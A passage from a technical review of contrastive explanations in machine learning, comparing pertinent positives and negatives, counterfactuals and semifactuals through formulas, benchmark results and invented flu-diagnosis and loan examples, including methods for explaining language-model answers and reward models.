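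minimise the distance between x₀ and x, subject to s(y₀, y) ≥ δ

where x₀ is the original prompt, x is the edited one, y₀ and y are the model's answers to them, s is the chosen score and δ is the difference required.

To make an edit, the program masks a piece of the prompt and has a separate model fill the gap with other words. It then sends the new prompt to the language model and scores the answer. The simpler version of the search tries every piece in turn, keeps the best edit and repeats the search if the answer hasn't changed enough. If a 300-word prompt is split into single words, the language model must produce 300 answers before the program chooses its first edit. The budgeted version divides a fixed number of queries between new edits of the original prompt and further edits of the most promising ones. This makes long prompts practical, but the program tries fewer edits and may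 miss a smaller one that would have worked.

The choice of score determines the kind of explanation. One score measures whether the new answer contradicts the old one, and another measures whether it is less preferable. In an invented example, the prompt is "Can I keep cooked rice for a week?" and the answer is "No. Eat it within a day." The table applies these two scores to the example, along with a third that compares only the wording.

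| Edited prompt | New answer | Contradicts the old one? | Less preferable for the original prompt? | Different wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I keep *uncooked* rice for a week? | Yes, it lasts for months. | yes | yes | yes |
| Can I keep cooked rice for a *dog*? | Plain rice is fine for dogs in small amounts. | no | yes | yes |
| Can *we* keep cooked rice for a week? | Cooked rice should be gone by tomorrow. | no | no | yes |

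Only the first edit shows a reader why the answer was no. The second changes the subject, and a good answer to a different question will usually be a poor answer to the original one. The third changes the meaning least, and a score based on wording would accept it, so the program could report that the answer depends on the word "I". In the experiments by Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, the search's success rate also varied with the score used.

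Two answers to the same prompt may also differ by chance, because many language models pick their words partly at random. Unless the model's settings remove the randomness, a user needs several answers to the original prompt to know how much they vary without any edit. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues against the alternative of forcing the new answer to stay as close as possible to the old one, as some methods for generating counterfactual text do, because an explanation of this kind needs a clearly different answer.

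The program returns only an edited prompt and its different answer. With little extra computation, it could also return an edited prompt that kept the answer much the same, because every search passes through prompts whose answers did not change enough to meet the threshold. The most heavily edited of these would show what the answer did not depend on. They would be semifactuals rather than pertinent positives, because the infilling model replaces words instead of removing them. For the same reason, the edited prompt that the program does return is a counterfactual rather than a pertinent negative.

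### Current language models

Few researchers have applied paired explanations to newer language models. It is more common to ask a model to edit its own input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model classify a paragraph, rewrite it with minimal changes to get the opposite answer, and classify the result. The model is not asked for a rewrite that keeps the original answer.

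Language models often fail to write edits that change their own answer as intended. In one set of tests in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), one model gave the intended new answer for 32% of its own edits and another for 84%, on the same data. When the earlier instructions were left in the conversation while the model classified its edit, the second model's rate fell from 84% to 32%, and a third model's rose from 49% to 78%. Researchers therefore need to check a model's own counterfactuals as they would any others, and to specify what else the model can see during the check.

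In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) return to reward models and two-sided tests. They argue that a fixed list of attributes may be too coarse and may miss whatever lies outside it. They instead train a language model to describe, in its own words, behaviours in the higher-scoring answer that are weaker or missing in the lower-scoring one. To check a description, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. A description can pass both tests without reversing the preference. Descriptions that pass both become good examples in a further round of training, and the rest become bad examples.

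On three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed both tests. The rate was 19% to 23% for Jiang and colleagues' method, which He and colleagues used as a baseline. That method was built to return rewritten answers rather than descriptions, so the test may not suit it. GPT-4o reached 35% to 38% without any training on the rewards. This is more than half of the improvement from the baseline to the trained explainers, so describing behaviours freely seems to have helped at least as much as the extra training.

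The two tests come close to the original pairing of presence and absence, but with a behaviour instead of a pixel or a symptom. They also share the problem of imperfect rewrites, because a language model makes both changes and may correct the typing errors as it does so. Even after training on this test, the explainers failed it for more than half of the behaviours they named.

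## How these explanations differ from counterfactual explanations

The methods for prompts and answers accept any rewrite that changes the outcome, whether it adds or removes something, so their results are counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made this kind of explanation popular in machine learning. One of its examples is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. A pertinent negative also describes a nearby input with a different outcome, and many researchers treat pertinent negatives and counterfactual explanations as the same thing. The two have similar formulas but can give different answers for the same input.

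### The two objectives, term by term

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score the user asks for, and d is a measure of distance. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. For a pertinent negative, the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) of 2018 minimises

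c · f_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂².

The first terms of the two formulas have similar roles, and the program has to search for a suitable λ just as it does for c. But the squared loss needs a target and penalises scores on either side of it, whereas the hinge loss f_neg stops falling once any other class leads by the margin κ. The user therefore chooses the foil with the squared loss, while the hinge loss leads to whichever class is easiest to reach.

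In the distance they recommend, Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the changes, as CEM does in ‖δ‖₁, and this leaves most features unchanged. They first divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far its values typically lie from the median. If incomes typically lie 15,000 euros from the median and debts 3,000, a change of 5,000 counts as 0.33 for income and 1.67 for debt. CEM makes no such correction, and pixels don't need one because they all have the same scale. (A yes-or-no feature has a median absolute deviation of zero unless its two values are equally common, so symptoms would need some other weight.)

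The autoencoder term has no counterpart in the first formula. In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues kept each feature within the range seen in the training data, but that doesn't rule out odd combinations of features.

The most important difference is a constraint that appears in neither sum. The altered input x′ may differ from x in any direction, whereas δ may only add to x. CEM therefore needs a definition of what counts as absent. The counterfactual method doesn't need one, but it depends on the choice of distance.

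Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, an admission test. They then asked what would have to be different about each student for the network to predict an average grade. The table gives the answers for one student with a low predicted grade.

| Distance | Grade average | LSAT score | Race |
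|---|---|---|---|
| (original student) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

When the program uses unscaled squared changes, one grade point counts as much as one test point, so it tends to change the grades. For another student, it proposed a grade average of −1.6. Scaling the changes prevented this, and using absolute changes left the grades unchanged.

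The counterfactuals found with all three distances changed this student's race, which is evidence that the network's prediction depends on it. A pertinent negative could miss this dependence. In MACEM, the version of the method for tables, the base value is the most frequent category. If most of the students are white, changing "black" to "white" moves towards the base value, which a pertinent negative isn't allowed to do. The pertinent positive might still reveal the dependence, if the prediction would no longer be low without "black". Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

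### Six ways to overturn one diagnosis

For the flu classifier, we can count exactly what the ban on deletions excludes. The first patient has a cough, a fever and a cold, and a score of 12. With a margin of 5, a diagnosis of pneumonia needs a score of −5 or less, so the changes must lower the score by at least 17 points. No single change lowers it by more than 11, but six of the ten possible pairs of changes lower it enough.

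| Changes | New score | Squared loss for a target of −5 | Pertinent negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove cold, add chills | −6 | 1 | no |
| remove fever and cold | −7 | 4 | no |
| remove cold, add sputum | −7 | 4 | no |
| remove fever, add chills | −9 | 16 | no |
| add sputum and chills | −9 | 16 | yes |
| remove fever, add sputum | −10 | 25 | no |

Without the ban on deletions, CEM's sum would be the same for all six, since each has a hinge loss of −5 and an elastic net of 2.2. The squared loss differs between them because it penalises every point beyond the target. If all changes are weighted equally, the formula of Wachter and colleagues favours removing the cold and adding chills. That preference comes only from the choice of target, and a diagnosis with a score of −6 is no better an explanation than one with −9.

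Sputum and chills are the most useful pair for a doctor deciding which further symptoms to look for. If the doctor suspects that someone recorded the fever and the cold by mistake, they need the second row, which no pertinent negative can provide.

The two methods agree for a patient with no symptoms, because there is nothing to remove. The pneumonia patient with all five symptoms and a score of −9 is at the other extreme. If we drop the margin, removing the sputum or the chills changes her diagnosis to flu, with a score of 2 or 1 respectively. But she has no pertinent negative, because she already has every symptom that could be added.

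Recoding the features can remove a pertinent negative. If two features were recoded as "no sputum" and "no chills", as in the first section, the first patient would have all five features, and adding sputum would count as deleting "no sputum". He would then have no pertinent negative, although the classifier would treat every patient as before. All six counterfactuals would remain, because each would still change two features.

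For loans, the ban on deletions can rule out the smallest change that would lead to approval. The invented applicant in the section on loans could get approval by earning 10,000 euros more or by paying off 5,000 euros of debt. If distance is measured in plain euros, paying off the debt is the nearest counterfactual. It is also the pertinent negative when the base values are medians. When the base values are zero, paying off debt counts as a deletion, so it can't be the pertinent negative.

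Counterfactuals have a similar problem, because which one is nearest depends on how distance is measured. If each change is divided by the typical deviation given above, 15,000 for income and 3,000 for debt, then earning 10,000 more is a distance of 0.67 and paying off 5,000 is a distance of 1.67, so the nearest counterfactual is the higher income. An applicant who wants good advice has as much reason to ask about the distance measure as about the base values.

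### Are they the same thing?

Artelt and Hammer argue that computing a pertinent negative is the same problem as computing a counterfactual. They write the search for a pertinent negative as

minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to h(x₀ + δ) = y′

where h is the classifier and y′ is a class other than the original one. Replacing x₀ + δ with x′ turns this into a search for the nearest x′ of class y′, which is a counterfactual.

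The substitution is correct, but their formula lets δ be any list of numbers, positive or negative, so they have already dropped the ban on deletions before they compare the two problems. With symptoms as features and a margin of 5, their formula would have six equally good solutions for the flu patient, five of which delete at least one symptom. Dhurandhar and colleagues restrict δ to the parts missing from the input, so the equivalence doesn't hold for their definition.

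Every pertinent negative is a counterfactual in the broad sense, because it is an altered input with a different outcome, though it may not be the nearest one. A program for finding counterfactuals can also find pertinent negatives if it accepts rules about the direction of change. *CARLA*, a benchmark by Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), includes one such program. Their example of a rule is that a person may gain a PhD but not lose one. Applying a rule like this to every feature prevents deletions. Artelt and Hammer's advice to reuse efficient counterfactual solvers therefore still works, provided the solver accepts such rules.

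Other researchers use the words differently again:

- Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers, say only that pertinent negatives are "related to" counterfactuals.
- Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, use "contrastive" for a family that includes counterfactuals, semifactuals and adversarial examples.
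- State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, use "contrastive explanation" for the different-outcome example alone. They avoid "counterfactual" because statisticians who study causes use it for a related but different idea.
- Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, write that some authors call a counterfactual a "pertinent positive". Later on the same page, they equate counterfactuals with pertinent negatives. The first is presumably a slip.

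State and colleagues' reason is good. In a causal model, changing one feature can change others. For example, a higher income may come with more years in a job, which may also affect the loan decision (adapted from Pawelczyk and colleagues). Wachter and colleagues explicitly hold everything else constant, as does CEM, so neither method predicts what would happen if the applicant got a raise.

A reader can't tell from the word "contrastive" whether an explanation includes a same-class example. For someone comparing methods, that matters more than whether a pertinent negative counts as a kind of counterfactual.

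### What to change and why it happened

Verma and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of explanation by purpose. In their example, a bank rejects Alice's mortgage application, and she asks why and what she can do about it. The answer to the first question might be that her credit score was too low, and the answer to the second might be to earn $10,000 more or get a master's degree. They write that counterfactuals answer the second question but do not explicitly answer the first.

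The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Alice can already infer from "too low" that a higher credit score would have helped. Wachter and colleagues also intended counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change. Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted only to explain why an input belongs to its class, but a pertinent negative for a rejected loan reads like advice.

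The purposes lead to different rules about which features may change. Advice should never involve becoming younger or changing race, so methods for giving advice hold such features fixed. But an applicant who suspects discrimination needs a method that can change race, because a counterfactual that changes only race would be the best evidence. As Verma and colleagues point out, advice also holds only if the bank still uses the same classifier when the applicant returns. An explanation of the first decision stays true even after the bank replaces the classifier.

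The pertinent positive is the part of a contrastive explanation that clearly goes beyond counterfactuals. Counterfactuals do not identify the main reason for the original decision, which Verma and colleagues list as an open problem, and they suggest combining counterfactuals with methods that do. The flu patient's fever and cold are such a reason, and the doctor could not learn from any of the six changes in the table that these two symptoms are enough on their own.

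### Pertinent positives and semifactuals

Like a pertinent positive, a semifactual keeps the original class. Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual as the nearest permitted example with a different prediction, and a semifactual as the farthest one with the same prediction. But the search for a pertinent positive may only delete features.

For the first flu patient, the two searches give the same result. If we again drop the margin, the farthest input that still gets a diagnosis of flu is fever alone, which is also the pertinent positive. They differ for a patient who has only a fever. Her pertinent positive is the fever, since deleting it would change the diagnosis. But three other inputs are equally far from her and still get a diagnosis of flu:

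| Semifactual for a patient with only a fever | Score |
|---|---|
| add cough, cold and chills | 2 |
| add cough, cold and sputum | 1 |
| replace the fever with a cough and a cold | 1 |

The first two semifactuals show that the diagnosis stays the same when the patient has one of the symptoms of pneumonia, provided that the patient also has a cough and a cold. The third shows that flu doesn't require a fever. The pertinent positive contains none of this information, but it does identify fever as a sufficient feature. The semifactuals don't, because the first two list fever with other symptoms and the third leaves it out.

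The farthest example can also be useless. For an approved loan applicant, it may be a millionaire, and "even if you had been a millionaire, we would have lent you the money" explains nothing. A helpful semifactual changes the case towards the opposite decision, here a rejection, as in "even if you had earned 5,000 less, we would have lent you the money". Poché and colleagues draw the semifactual close to the boundary between the classes, but their formula guarantees this only if the permitted examples are suitably limited.

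In many cases, the "even if" explanation that MACEM produced for a rejected loan changes the application in the applicant's favor. Raising a below-median income to the median usually brings the applicant closer to approval, so it is informative that the bank would still reject the loan.

### CEM in a benchmark of counterfactuals

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared eleven methods, including CEM, which they used to generate counterfactuals. The table gives some of their results for a neural network on two datasets, Adult (census records used to predict income) and Give Me Some Credit. "Unneeded changes" is the average number of changes they could undo without losing the new outcome. "Similar neighbours" is the share of nearby data points that also get the desired outcome, which is higher when the counterfactual lies well inside the other class.

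| Method | Unneeded changes, Adult / credit | Similar neighbours, Adult / credit | Success, Adult / credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 3.96 / 5.46 | 0.26 / 0.95 | 100% / 100% |
| CEM with an autoencoder | 9.68 / 8.40 | 0.12 / 1.00 | 100% / 100% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.45 / 6.56 | 0.23 / 0.58 | 50% / 100% |
| DiCE | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.90 | 100% / 100% |
| FACE (nearest-neighbour version) | 5.11 / 9.00 | 0.60 / 0.98 | 100% / 100% |

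CEM always found an answer, in about a second, but on average four or five of the changes in each answer were unnecessary. This is a serious failing for a method meant to find a minimal change, because the explanation then lists features whose absence had nothing to do with the decision.

DiCE, which searches for several different counterfactuals at once, made far fewer unneeded changes. According to Verma and colleagues, its final step restores features to their original values as long as the model still predicts the new outcome. This may explain much of the difference, and a user could also apply the same step to CEM's answers.

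The autoencoder was meant to make the examples more realistic. On both datasets, it led to more unnecessary changes, and on Adult it also lowered the share of similar neighbours. With logistic regression, a simpler model, the autoencoder raised that share on Adult from 0.20 to 0.43, so its effect on realism depended on the model.

These results cover only CEM's pertinent negatives, and perhaps not exactly as CEM defines them. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not evaluate pertinent positives. They describe CEM as a search for counterfactuals that require small changes to the input, and their summary of the methods lists a rule about the direction of change for another program but none for CEM. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about CEM's search procedure, but not about whether separating presence from absence helps.

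### Steering towards a typical example

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, built a counterfactual method out of CEM's parts. They kept the hinge loss, the elastic net and, as an option, the autoencoder term. They dropped the ban on deletions and added

θ‖ENC(x₀ + δ) − proto‖₂²

where ENC is the compressing half of the autoencoder and θ is a weight. The prototype, proto, is the average compressed code of several examples of one class, chosen for their closeness to the original input. The program computes a prototype for every class, picks the nearest one from a class other than the original, and steers the search towards it.

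The prototype term was added because an autoencoder trained on all the classes can't tell whether an example suits its new class. In one example, minimising CEM's loss turned a 5 into an image that the classifier labelled a 3, but the autoencoder's reconstruction of that image looked like a 5. Another example is a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms on paper may raise the valuation above that figure, and the altered house may resemble houses in general, but its floor area is still that of a cheaper house. The prototype term also moves the other features towards values typical of the new class, which makes the explanation longer.

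The prototype also saves computation. If a model can only be queried, estimating its gradient takes two queries per feature, or 1,568 per step for a handwritten digit. Van Looveren and Klaise's method can drop the hinge loss and guide the search with the prototype alone, which takes only one query per step to check the class.

They measure the distance between two categories by how much the model's predictions, or the other features, differ between them. This avoids a weakness of MACEM, which places two categories close together merely because they are about equally common.

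Their method would be hard to combine with the rule that a pertinent negative can only add features. To become a typical 3, a 5 has to lose the upright stroke at its upper left and gain one at its upper right. A pertinent negative could add the second stroke but not remove the first.

### Do the examples have to be realistic?

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, object that contrastive explanations of the 2018 kind may be mathematically valid without matching any realistic case in the training data, which limits their practical use. They instead show the user the nearest training example with a different label. Poché and colleagues also favour real examples, which are plausible by definition and avoid using one model, such as an autoencoder, to explain another.

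In the benchmark, FACE, which returns only actual data points, made more unneeded changes than plain CEM on both datasets. Two real people differ in many ways that have no bearing on a loan, and the reader can't tell which differences mattered. A real example is also rarely a pertinent negative, since it would need everything the original has plus something more. For example, the nearest real patient with pneumonia may not have the original patient's fever.

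Another weakness of Zhu and colleagues' method is that its formula compares the classifier's prediction for the original input with the recorded label of the training example. If the classifier misclassifies that example, it may give both inputs the same class, and the example then shows no change in the classifier's output. Poché and colleagues avoid this by comparing two predictions.

Autoencoders and prototypes address the objection by making invented examples more realistic without limiting the search to existing ones. Wachter and colleagues argue instead that realism isn't always desirable, because they want people to be able to check their records for mistakes that affected the decision. A clerk who types one wrong digit can produce a combination of values that no real person has, so a search limited to realistic people might miss the mistake. Realism matters most when the explanation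 is meant as advice.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest choosing the type of explanation case by case. They would give no explanation when the model has seen too little similar data, a counterfactual when the classes overlap around the input, and feature attributions otherwise. In their experiments, counterfactuals were closer to the original input where the classes overlapped more. This is almost bound to happen when the counterfactual is the nearest example of another class, but the result does identify the cases where a small change makes a sensible explanation.

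### Do they help people?

Verma and colleagues regard a user study as the gold standard for counterfactuals intended as advice, but found none in the 39 papers they reviewed. Those papers instead reported measures such as the distance from the original input and the number of changed features. A short distance is a reasonable sign that a change is easy to make, but weak evidence that anyone understands the model better.

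The user studies cited in the two reviews mostly measure what people like. According to Verma and colleagues, studies by Binns and by Dodge found that users prefer counterfactuals to explanations by similar cases. But Poché and colleagues cite other studies in which similar cases were generally more convincing than other kinds of explanation. Neither set of findings shows that people could predict the model's behaviour. The 200-person study of face explanations, in which pertinent negatives did well, also relied on ratings.

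An experiment with the flu classifier could test how well people predict its diagnoses after seeing different kinds of explanation. Participants would see the same patients with a pertinent positive, a pertinent negative, an unrestricted counterfactual or a semifactual, and then guess its diagnosis for new patients. Including a new patient with fever, cold and sputum would test whether participants mistakenly think the pertinent positive guarantees the diagnosis.
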